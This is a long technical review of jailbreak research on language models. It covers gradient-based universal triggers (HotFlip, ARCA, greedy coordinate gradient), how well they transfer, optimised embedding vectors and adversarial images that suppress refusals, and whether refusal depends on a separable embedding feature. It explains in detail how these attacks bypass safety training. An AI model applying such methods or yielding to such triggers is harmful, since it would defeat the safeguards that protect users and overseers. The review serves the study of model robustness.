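HotFlip found separate changes for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one sequence that would work in front of any text. They optimized the average loss over many inputs, each with the same trigger attached. The search starts from a repeated filler word, averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses it to shortlist replacements for each position, and then computes the actual loss for each candidate. It also keeps several promising versions of the trigger, because the best swap at one position may depend on what comes next.

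They attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year and had not trained to refuse anything. The loss was low when the model gave high probability to the tokens of racist statements. At first the researchers took these statements from Twitter and used non-racist tweets as the user's text. They later found that thirty statements they had written themselves, with no user text, produced similar results. The attacker therefore needs little data and does not have to know what users will type.

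The search on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, returned a nonsensical six-token trigger. The researchers read 100 of the model's outputs and judged that 98% were racial or offensive and that 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. One of the tokens names a racial group, but when they gave the model that word alone, only 2% of 100 outputs were explicitly racist. When they replaced that token in the trigger with the name of another group, the model still produced abuse. The trigger seems to have caused racist writing in general rather than hostility to one group, though the same kind of search can also target a chosen demographic group.

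The trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which the search had never used. That model's outputs were more fluent, and 58% of them were explicitly racist. Chance could easily explain the gap between 63% and 58% in samples of about a hundred. However, this was an easy case for transfer, since the two models came from the same developer and differed mainly in size.

For some other tasks, Wallace and colleagues could explain why their triggers worked. One classifier labeled whether a second sentence followed from a first. Adding a single word cut its accuracy from about 90% to less than 1% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. In the training data, the effective words nearly always appeared in sentences that contradicted the first, so the classifier had learned to rely on them. The researchers found no such pattern for GPT-2.

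### Harmless prompts with toxic continuations

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for harmless prompts that lead to toxic outputs, since a racist continuation is less surprising if the prompt itself is offensive. They presented the search as a way for developers to find such failures before releasing a model.

Their objective scores the prompt as well as the output, rewarding prompt tokens that a classifier rates as harmless and output tokens that it rates as toxic. The search can also change the output, whereas Wallace and colleagues fixed the target statements in advance. A third term rewards a high log-probability of the output given the prompt. Without it, the search could pair any polite sentence with any insult, even one the model would never generate after that sentence.

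The ordinary swap estimate fails when the output can vary, because the gradient at an output token shows how that token affects later tokens but not how likely the model was to write it. The last token has no tokens after it, so the log-probability term contributes no gradient there. The researchers' method, ARCA, computes the missing part exactly, which takes one run of the model for the whole vocabulary. It estimates the rest by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, because an estimate from a single token gets worse with distance from that token. It then checks the leading candidates against the true objective.

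Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. ARCA reliably found harmless-to-toxic pairs on both. AutoPrompt, a 2020 search that uses the ordinary estimate throughout, never found one. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the output to a short toxic comment and searched only for the prompt. For three-token comments, ARCA and the competing searches failed more often than they succeeded. Among the three-token comments that at least one search managed to produce on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%.

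To count as harmless, a prompt could contain only tokens that each had a toxicity probability below 1%. This definition was narrow, because innocuous words can add up to an insinuation. The researchers avoided using a whole-sentence classifier in the objective, although it seems better suited to the task, because the search found nontoxic text that the classifier labeled toxic.

### Aiming for an affirmative opening

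By 2023, chat models refused many requests that GPT-2 would have continued. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, therefore searched for triggers that make the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, with a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by the subject. The loss in their search is lower when this opening is more probable. They expected a model that had started this way to go on to comply.

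Restating the request in the target text keeps the model's reply on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a trigger that makes the model drop the request and tell a joke. A complete harmful answer would be too restrictive a target, since many different answers would work and each fits only one request.

Greedy coordinate gradient, a method of searching for trigger words, is similar to AutoPrompt. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the trigger and tests replacements there. Greedy coordinate gradient makes a shortlist of replacements for every position, draws a random sample from all the shortlists together, runs the model on each sampled swap, and keeps the best. Both methods can test the same number of swaps per step, but AutoPrompt may find no improvement at its chosen position when there is a good swap at another.

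To make the trigger universal, the researchers summed the losses for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only after the trigger worked on the earlier ones. They could also sum losses from several models. Embeddings from different models may have different lengths, but the gradient can be expressed as one number per token in the vocabulary, so the search can add these numbers token by token across models that share a tokeniser.

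The researchers ran two tests on Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained partly on ChatGPT conversations, and on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first required the model to reproduce a chosen string exactly. The strings included profanity, threats, discriminatory statements, misinformation and advice on crime. Greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The second test measured how often the model complied with harmful requests on the same themes. A single trigger, tried on 100 requests that the search had not used, worked on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Both tests included some toxic text, but their success rates combine it with other kinds of harm.

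| Search | What can change | What produces a low loss | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Tokens before the user's text | High probability of racist statements | Racist text |
| Jones and colleagues | The prompt and the output | Harmless prompt tokens, toxic output tokens, and a probable link between them | Toxic text |
| Zou and colleagues, strings | The whole prompt | High probability of one exact string | Reproducing the string |
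| Zou and colleagues, requests | Tokens after a harmful request | High probability of an affirmative opening | Compliance |

### Why triggers look like nonsense

The objectives in Wallace et al. and Zou et al. don't reward readable text, so the search will keep a fragment of computer code followed by half a foreign word if that lowers the loss. Readable sentences are also a tiny fraction of all possible token sequences, so the search is unlikely to end on one. Changing one token at a time makes this even less likely, because getting from one good sentence to another usually means passing through several bad ones.

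The order of a trigger's tokens can matter even when the trigger looks random to a reader. Wallace and colleagues shuffled the tokens of triggers that made question-answering models give a chosen wrong answer. Most of the new orders worked much less well than the original, but the best worked almost as well.

Improbable text is easier to filter out, so attackers have a reason to prefer readable prompts. They can search for these by adding a perplexity term to the objective, as Jones and colleagues did for some of their searches. Jones and colleagues also fixed the opening words of the prompt, such as a celebrity's name followed by "is a". This produced more natural prompts, although many were still ungrammatical. Even without the perplexity term, prompts found on GPT-J had lower perplexity, as measured by GPT-3, than those found on the less capable GPT-2. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in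 *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, avoided visible nonsense by using random search to find strings of invisible characters. These strings left a request looking unchanged on screen but clearly shifted its embeddings in four open-weight models.

### When triggers transfer

Transfer matters most to an attacker who has the weights of one model but wants to attack another through its public service. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) gave early evidence that this would work, as triggers made for one type of classifier reduced the accuracy of a quite different type by between 14% and 51%. Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that led GPT-2 to produce a toxic comment and gave them to GPT-3, which produced toxic text for 20 of them.

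Zou and colleagues reported much higher figures for compliance. They optimised triggers on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, and tested them on hosted models with 388 harmful requests. The best single trigger worked on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a trigger. Counting a request as a success if any of several triggers worked raised the rates to 86.6% and 46.9%. On Claude 2, the rate by this second measure was only 2.1%. The researchers suggest that GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

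Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models and found transfer far less dependable. They made three triggers for each combination of source models and measured how much each trigger increased the rate of harmful replies. They used Llama Guard to judge the replies instead of searching for refusal phrases. The triggers worked on some models, but the average effect was zero on three: Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma and one version of Starling. All three were trained on human or automated preferences between answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much more vulnerable to the triggers, even when they refused most harmful requests without one.

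Triggers optimised directly on preference-trained models often failed too. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three such triggers raised the harmful-reply rate by an average of 4 percentage points, or one request in the set of 25. Triggers did not transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions in either direction. These results are hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results, so they do not dispute that good triggers exist. But they used a more varied set of requests and a stricter judge, and they averaged over repeated searches, most of which found nothing useful. That average is a better guide to what an attacker should expect than the success rate of a single trigger, which may reflect a lucky search.

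Too much optimisation can also reduce transfer. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the success rate on other models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. The later swaps probably relied on details that only the source models shared.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. They made 100 triggers for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried the triggers on the other requests. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, which is the average internal state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Triggers that pushed the state strongly against this direction transferred best, and triggers worked more easily on requests whose state was less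 far along it to begin with. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some triggers failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Triggers made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5, the easier target, than Qwen triggers did to Llama. This may be because a trigger that works on a resistant model is stronger than a weaker model requires. These findings concern refusals and may not apply to a model like GPT-2, which had no refusal training.

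Triggers from a single model can also differ widely in strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 triggers from Google's Gemma 2 2B on 741 harmful instructions and attributed the success of the strongest triggers to how much they dominate the model's attention. The average strength of triggers therefore understates the risk from someone who can make many and keep the best.

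### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran greedy coordinate gradient directly on three newer open-weight models. GPT-4o judged the replies harmful for 62.6% of safety-test requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B, and 4.0% to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Searching for refusal phrases instead would have put Qwen's rate at 93.3%. On requests to write harmful code, GPT-OSS-20B's rate rose to 12.3%.

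The researchers attribute the decline to size, since GPT-OSS-20B has 40 times as many parameters as the Qwen model. But the three models also come from different developers, with different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers also kept the search short to save computation, which may have weakened the attack most on the hardest model. A longer search might do better than 4.0%.

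*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the most recent transfer results. It tests planted text meant to make an AI agent carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The researchers optimised triggers on Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and some for many, and applied them unchanged to seven other models.

| Model | Success of single-task triggers | Success of universal triggers |
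|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Universal triggers did worse than single-task ones on the source model but better on the larger Qwen models, which fits the idea that narrow optimisation hurts transfer. Triggers transferred substantially within the Qwen family but failed to transfer between the two Llama 2 models. This may be partly because the tasks differ, since hijacking an agent does not always require overcoming a refusal.

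Outside the Qwen family, transferred triggers almost always failed. Zou and colleagues reported much higher success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Meade and colleagues caution that hosted services may have unseen filters or patches against known triggers, so a low rate may not be due to the model alone. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out such filters and optimise triggers on the model directly.

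None of these low rates measures toxic text separately. The 2025 and 2026 tests counted harmful compliance and hijacked tasks, whereas Wallace and colleagues counted racist statements. A model that resists a trigger meant to extract hacking instructions might still produce abuse under a trigger optimised for abuse. Testing this would require optimising triggers for that purpose.

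## Optimised input vectors that match no text

A trigger search has to end on real tokens so that someone can type the result. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can instead feed in any vectors, as Schwinn and colleagues did in 2024. Some figures differ between their preprint and the later conference paper because the conference paper used different requests and a different test of success.

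### The objective and the update

The attacker starts with a harmful request and the opening of a reply that agrees to it. They place a few extra vectors after the request's embeddings and adjust only those vectors to lower the loss on the opening. If x stands for the request's embeddings, v for the extra vectors and y for the wanted opening, the attack on a single request looks for

the v that minimises L(x, v; y)

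where L is the loss from the toy example, applied to every token of the opening. A universal attack looks for one v that works with many requests, each with its own opening, and so minimises the average:

(1/N) × [L(x₁, v; y₁) + L(x₂, v; y₂) + … + L(x_N, v; y_N)]

Wallace and colleagues also averaged the loss over many inputs when they searched for their GPT-2 trigger. An attacker who finds a universal v can attach it to requests that were not part of the search.

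To lower the loss, the researchers repeated one simple update:

new v = old v − step size × sign(gradient)

The sign function turns each positive number in the gradient into 1 and each negative number into −1. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1), as in the example of token swaps, and the step size is 0.5. The signs are (1, −1), so the vector moves by (−0.5, +0.5). The predicted change in loss is −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5. The predicted fall always equals the step size times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, here 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

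Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, a version that rescales the gradient, and one that uses momentum from earlier steps. They found that the signed update was the most stable.

### Why free vectors are easier to optimise

In the example of token swaps, the loss at a point (x, y) differed from its starting value by 2x − y + 3x². At (−0.5, 0.5) the actual change is −0.75, only half the predicted fall. But the attacker can recompute the gradient there and step again. The second step lands on (0, 1), where the loss is 1 below its starting value. That happens to be the embedding of the best of the three candidate tokens, so a search restricted to those tokens would have to stop. The third step reaches (−0.5, 1.5), which matches no token, and the loss is now 1.75 below the start. (The toy formula would let the loss fall forever, whereas a real loss cannot go below zero.)

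The lowest loss possible with free vectors is never higher than the lowest possible with tokens, because every token's embedding is itself a vector the attacker could choose. Free vectors are also easier to optimise. Swapping a token jumps to a distant point where the gradient's prediction may be badly wrong, but an attacker with free vectors can take steps small enough for the prediction to be accurate. The attacker can also update every number in the vectors with one gradient calculation, even though 20 extra vectors in a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers contain 81,920 in total. Greedy coordinate gradient has to run the model on a whole batch of candidate swaps to change one token.

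In the conference paper's comparison, the continuous attack took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds of computation, depending on the model, while four attacks that produce text took between about three and a half minutes and 37 minutes.

This method is fast, but nobody can type the resulting vectors as text. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack stopped working when they replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) adjusted the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding new ones. The changes were so small that rounding to the nearest tokens gave back the original request word for word. The models would often refuse that text but comply with the adjusted vectors.

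Vectors that match no text can still be used indirectly to produce text prompts for attacking other models. Schwinn and colleagues attached universal vectors to Llama 2 and asked it to write prompts that would get another model to comply with harmful requests. Llama 2 generally declined without the vectors, and its success rate was 0%. With them, it wrote 200 prompts for each request, and the researchers report a success rate of 43.6%.

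### Success on harmful requests

The conference paper uses requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing attacks, and the judge model that comes with it. The researchers checked the replies at 20 points during the optimisation and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of them. By this measure, attacks tuned to one request at a time succeeded on 100% of requests for all five models in the main comparison, two of which had extra training to resist attacks. The rate was also 100% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the others.

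The preprint used a different collection of 520 requests and searched the replies for refusal phrases. It reports success rates under two counting rules. The stricter rule uses only the first point in the search at which the model would produce the wanted opening, while the more generous rule counts a success at any check. For Llama 2, switching to the generous rule raised the rate from 68.5% to 100% with 20 extra vectors, as described earlier, and from 53.8% to 89.4% with one. The other models gained much less because they started above 90%.

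The agreeable opening did not guarantee compliance. In nearly a third of cases, Llama 2 wrote "Sure, here is" and then still produced a refusal phrase.

Some of the attacks counted as failures probably succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues list twelve requests that Mistral never carried out under most versions of the attack. Eleven mention illegal drugs and the other asks how to "evade taxes legally", so all contain the letters "legal". Li and colleagues, who took their list of refusal phrases from the same source as Schwinn and colleagues, warn that matching against it can misclassify harmful replies as refusals because they contain a term about legality. A reply that repeated the wording of one of the twelve requests could have failed the test for that reason alone.

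In both versions, the researchers gave the model the request, the extra vectors and the opening of the wanted reply, so the model was continuing a sentence that already expressed agreement. Anyone who has the weights can insert such an opening without optimising anything. The paper does not report how often the opening alone would have been enough, so it is hard to say how much of the success is due to the vectors.

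### Universal vectors against retraining

Schwinn and colleagues compared universal vectors with retraining meant to remove Llama 2's refusals. The retraining took 50 steps on 100 conversations in which an assistant had behaved badly. Optimising the vectors required no examples of bad behaviour, only requests and the openings of replies that agreed to them.

| | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
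| Share of requests used to optimise the vectors | 25% | 50% |
| Success of universal vectors on the remaining requests | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Success of the retrained model | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Steps before the vectors matched retraining | 30 | 9 |

The vectors also required much less memory, so there is good evidence that they need fewer resources. The evidence that they work better is weaker. The conference paper reports a gap of 2.8 percentage points on roughly a hundred requests, which is about three requests and could easily be chance. The retrained model's rate is also exactly the same in the preprint and the conference paper, although the requests and how they were split changed. The researchers may have carried the figure over from the preprint, in which case the two percentages in the conference paper come from different tests.

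The comparison also depends on when the search stops. The preprint's 93.6% was the rate after 90 steps. By the end of the full search, the rate on the same split had fallen to between 66.9% and 89.7%, depending on the number of vectors. The retraining was also modest, at 50 steps on 100 conversations, and an attacker could easily extend it.

Retraining changes the model file, which can then be passed on and used with any ordinary program, a practical advantage that success rates don't measure. Extra vectors have to be supplied with every prompt, so they only work with serving software that accepts vectors.

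### Toxicity and perplexity under attack

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether the attack made replies more abusive. They used the toxicity classifier toxic-bert to score replies produced with and without the attack, then compared the two sets of scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together to determine whether one set tends to rank higher.

The rise in toxicity was statistically significant for Llama 2 (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁴) and for Mistral (p = 0.0066), and Mistral's p-value stays below 0.05 after correction for running several tests. For Vicuna the p-value was 0.73, so the test gives no evidence that the attack changed the toxicity of its replies. Vicuna may already have complied with many of the requests, which would leave the attack little to change. The preprint and the conference paper report identical p-values, so the values in both apparently come from the preprint's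 requests.

A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if the attack had no effect, not how large the difference is. The researchers also plotted the number of toxic replies against the loss that the attack had reached on Llama 2, and found many more toxic replies at low loss. This doesn't establish that the objective drives toxicity, because the chart shows counts instead of rates. If most replies came from stages of the search where the loss was already low, most of the toxic ones would too.

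Perplexity fell under attack, most of all for Mistral. This is separate evidence that the replies were readable. However, perplexity as usually defined cannot be less than 1, and the researchers plot values far below 1 and select example replies with a perplexity under 0.5. They may have plotted the average loss instead. If so, the direction of the change still holds, but the numbers can't be compared with perplexities from other papers.

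Some runs produced repetitive text, which also has low perplexity. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked the two models that had extra protective training, some starting points for the search led to replies that repeated a single character, so the researchers chose a different starting point for those models to get better text.

### From an agreeable opening to toxic text

The attack makes the model more likely to agree to a request, and nothing in its objective refers to abuse. Whether the reply is toxic depends largely on the request. Some of the requests are for threats and bullying, so a model that stops refusing will write more of both. The rise in Llama 2's toxicity scores could therefore be a side effect of the model complying with these requests.

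One result suggests that compliance does not fully explain the toxicity. The retrained Llama 2 complied with 88.8% of requests, not much less than the attacked model, but its replies scored significantly lower for toxicity. The difference might come from the attack itself, or from the agreeable openings that the attacked model was continuing. A cleaner experiment would attach the optimised vectors to harmless requests and count how many replies are abusive, but Schwinn and colleagues did not run it. They also did not compare how the attacked models treated different social groups, so their results do not measure bias.

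The toxicity classifier misses subtler abuse, so Vicuna's replies could have become nastier without a change in score. It also reacts to explicit words that a reply merely repeats from the request.

The paper also does not establish whether the replies were useful. One example, picked at random from replies that passed filters for low perplexity and some toxicity, gives a guide to fraud in response to a question about killing a neighbour. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether replies to harmful requests were correct, or whether aiming for agreement makes a model invent more.

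Schwinn and colleagues did check correctness in a different experiment, which tested whether a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books still knew about them. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and optimised the input vectors to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to answer, using a target opening that didn't contain the answer. The original Llama 2 got 34.5% right and the version trained to forget got 3.6%. Under the best attack, the second model produced the right answer at least once for 30.9% of questions, so it had kept much of the knowledge.

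That figure also counts a question as solved if any of many attempts contained the right word. In the preprint, when an attack produced the agreeable opening, the average chance of a correct answer was only 9.7%. One reply about the three-headed dog in the first book counted as correct even though it made several false starts before naming Fluffy. The model had been trained to forget this material, so the rate would probably be higher for knowledge that a model has kept.

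### Overfitting

An attack overfits when it keeps lowering the loss on the chosen opening while the rest of the reply gets worse. The opening might be a dozen tokens long, while the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers, so many settings of those numbers will make the opening almost certain. Some of these settings will also disrupt the model's ability to write a sensible continuation, but the loss doesn't penalise this because it is computed only on the opening.

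Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks from the last step of the search were less successful than attacks from earlier steps in every setting they examined. On Vicuna, universal attacks with 20 vectors succeeded on 71.2% of requests at the final step, compared with 87.1% for five vectors. On the Harry Potter questions, universal attacks recovered 30.9% of answers with one or five vectors and 25.5% with 20. Attacks tuned to a single question did worse than universal ones. A vector that has to work for many questions is less closely fitted to any one of them. Vectors that had moved a long way from their starting point were associated with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers.

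Using more vectors sometimes helped. Against Llama 2, the final universal attack improved from 79.4% with one vector to 95.6% with 20 when tested on the same requests used to optimise it. On requests held back from the search, it did best with one vector, a pattern typical of overfitting.

The preprint cites the same danger as a reason not to change the request's own embeddings. Li and colleagues doubted that this restriction was necessary and changed those embeddings directly, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. Most replies stayed on topic. Two model judges agreed that 72% to 79% of replies to one set of requests were harmful, depending on the model, and 38% to 50% of replies to another. How far the vectors move therefore seems to matter more than which ones the attacker changes.

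### Reruns on newer models

Two groups have rerun the attack by Schwinn and colleagues on models released after the preprint. Both used it as a baseline for their own competing methods, so they had less reason than its inventors to tune it well.

Li and colleagues tested it on two older and two newer models. They scored one final reply per request by searching for refusal phrases and, separately, by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classify the reply. A reply counted as harmful only if both models classified it as harmful. AdvBench in the table is a set of 520 requests that Zou and colleagues introduced.

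| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, judged harmful | HarmBench, no refusal phrase | HarmBench, judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70% | 46% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41% | 49% | 67% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 18% | 47% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 18% | 92% | 17% |

These rates are far below the original 100%, partly because the test scored a single reply instead of accepting any of 20, and partly because the judges were stricter. The phrase search can be misleading. It counted nearly all attacks on Llama-3.2-3B as successes, but fewer than a quarter of the replies it passed on AdvBench can have been harmful by the judges' standard. Li and colleagues describe replies that pass the search without being harmful as repetitive text or headings with nothing under them. For Llama 2 on AdvBench, by contrast, the judges found more harmful replies than the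 phrase search did.

In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) used 100 requests and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 20 replies was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the replies, and the researchers read every reply it labelled unsafe. They also report how often each model failed without any attack, which considerably changes how to interpret the results.

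| Model | Without attack | With continuous attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% | +50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% | +82 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | +59 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% | +32 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% | −29 |

The average success rate was 81%, but this was only 33 points higher than with no attack. SmolLM3-3B complied with almost every request even without the attack. On Mistral the attack made harmful replies less common, possibly because the vectors damaged the text, though the researchers don't examine the cause. Adding random noise to the request's embeddings, without using gradients, eventually succeeded on every request on all six models. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the noise attack got up to 160 tries on the hardest requests and the other attacks got 20. Still, some of the apparent success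 of optimisation may come simply from moving a model away from the inputs it was trained on.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, 2026) tested a related attack that makes signed-gradient changes of limited size to the input embeddings. With one step, it succeeded on 12.6% of HarmBench requests for Qwen3-4B, 24.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.6% for Llama 2. With ten steps, the rates were 35.6%, 72.1% and 49.3%, each uncertain by five or six points. These gains are consistent with the gradient being reliable only over short distances. Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, was the most resistant of the three and also had low attack success rates in the tests by Li and colleagues. But Qwen2.5-3B, from 2024, was easier to attack than Llama 2, from 2023, so newer models are not always more resistant.

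These three studies tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest open-weight models of 2026 would respond. All three measured compliance with harmful requests rather than toxicity, so the only toxicity scores for this attack are still those from 2024.

### Images as input vectors

Many models now accept images as well as text. An encoder turns each image into vectors, which enter the model's layers alongside the token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any entry in the embedding table, so an image is an ordinary, permitted way to give a model continuous input.

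An attacker can optimise an image much as Schwinn and colleagues optimised their extra vectors. *Retention Score* (2024) describes how Carlini and colleagues connected the whole calculation in 2023, from the raw pixels to the scores for the next token, so that they could compute a gradient for every pixel. The attacker uses these gradients to adjust the pixels and make a chosen text more probable. This allows somewhat less freedom than optimising vectors, because pixel values must stay within a fixed range and the image has to pass through the encoder. Some attacks also limit how far each pixel may change, so that the picture still looks normal. However, anyone can upload the resulting image, even to a hosted service that doesn't accept raw vectors. The attacker still needs a model's weights to compute the gradients, and an image optimised on that model may not work on the hosted one.

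In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues (2023) optimised an image to make a model more likely to produce a small set of abusive statements about social groups, much as Wallace and colleagues had done with tokens. They paired the image with 1,225 prompts from the most challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API and Detoxify. The image made toxic continuations much more common. Attacks on people's identity rose most, as expected from the target statements, but other kinds of toxicity rose too. The same image could also make the model follow harmful instructions unrelated to those statements.

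This result is better evidence about toxicity than the tests with agreeable openings, because the objective and the measurement both concern abusive text. Its main weakness is that the prompts were chosen to draw out toxic continuations, so it may not apply to everyday use. A rise in attacks on people's identity also doesn't measure bias.

Later work reports similar effects, though still on models from around 2023. In *JaiLIP* (2025), Perspective flagged 33.7% of BLIP-2's replies for some kind of toxicity when the model was given an unmodified image, and 69.2% when the image was optimised. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) optimised images to draw harmful content from harmless prompts, so the requests don't explain the harm. Those images also worked on models not used in the optimisation, and they strengthened triggers made with greedy coordinate gradient.

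## What in an embedding sets off a refusal

An attacker can find vectors that stop a model from refusing without knowing why they work. Evidence suggests that refusal depends on the model's internal state after several layers of processing. Researchers have also reported that the embeddings of harmful words share a feature that triggers refusal when it is strong enough, but the evidence for this is much weaker. If this feature exists, an attack would only need to weaken it, and developers would know which part of the embedding to protect.

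### Fifty refused words and fifty accepted ones

In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put words one at a time into the same request for a tutorial on how to make something. They picked 50 words, such as "bomb" and "malware", that led Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse, and 50, such as "research", that led to an ordinary answer. They then took each word's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

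They first used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to three dimensions, the directions in which the set varies most. A clustering program then divided the points into two groups without using the labels. The groups matched the refused and accepted words with an adjusted Rand index of 0.813, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random groupings average 0.

Next they kept 50 directions and fitted a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and uses the sign of the total to label the word. Geometrically, the classifier is a flat plane with one label on each side. Its accuracy was 97.5%. The researchers also measured how far each word was from the plane:

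d(x) = (w · x + b) / |w|

Here x is the word's vector, w the list of weights, b the offset and |w| the length of w. If w is (3, 4) and b is −5, then |w| is 5. The point (2, 1) has a distance of (6 + 4 − 5) / 5 = 1 from the plane, and the point (0, 0) has a distance of −1, which puts it on the other side.

The average distance was +0.133 for refused words and −0.110 for accepted words. Zhang and colleagues report that the model consistently refused above 0.025, complied below −0.025, and could do either between those values. They conclude that the model's safeguards work like a comparator, blocking a request when an embedding crosses the threshold.

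### What a plane can separate by chance

The meaning of the 97.5% accuracy depends on which words the researchers used to calculate it. A classifier can do well on the words it was fitted to and badly on new ones, so researchers usually hold some back for testing. Zhang and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy without mentioning any held-out words. The figure can't be a share of 100 words, because that would mean 97.5 correct answers. It could be 39 correct answers on 40 held-out words, which would be good evidence that the classifier works on new words, or 78 on 80 training words, which would be almost no evidence of that.

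The reason comes from a 1965 result by Thomas Cover, which counts the ways to label a set of points so that a plane can separate the two labels. For example, if each corner of a square is coloured red or blue, there are 16 possible colourings. A straight line can separate the colours in 14 of them, including the two that use only one colour. No line can separate them in the other two, where opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

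*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's reasoning, which adds one point at a time. A line can separate all eight colourings of three corners of the square. For six of these, the line could pass through the fourth corner, and tilting it slightly would put that corner on either side, so each gives two separable colourings of all four corners. For the other two, the fourth corner can fall on only one side, so each gives one. The total is 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14.

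Repeating this step gives a general formula. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the number of separable labellings of m points in n dimensions is at most

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the square, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. For 100 points in 50 dimensions, it comes to 58% of all possible labellings, and for 80 points it comes to more than 99%. Someone could therefore label 80 points by tossing a coin and still expect to find a plane that separates them perfectly. A plane that is allowed two mistakes would fit even more of the labellings.

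These percentages apply to points in general position, which rules out special alignments such as three points on one line. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. Related words tend to have related embeddings, so the percentages are best treated as upper limits for real vocabulary. They are still high enough that accuracy on the training words would prove little.

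Zhang and colleagues add that the separation must also exist in the original 4,096 dimensions. This is true but uninformative, because in that many dimensions a plane can separate up to 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. The same would hold for 100 words split arbitrarily into two groups of 50.

### How the words were different

The clustering result is better evidence, and it shows that the embeddings of the two lists do differ. The program worked in three dimensions and did not have the labels, so it could not fit a plane to them. The published list actually has 53 accepted entries, because "balance", "positivity" and "respect" each appear twice. With all 103 entries counted, an index of 0.813 corresponds to five entries in the wrong group.

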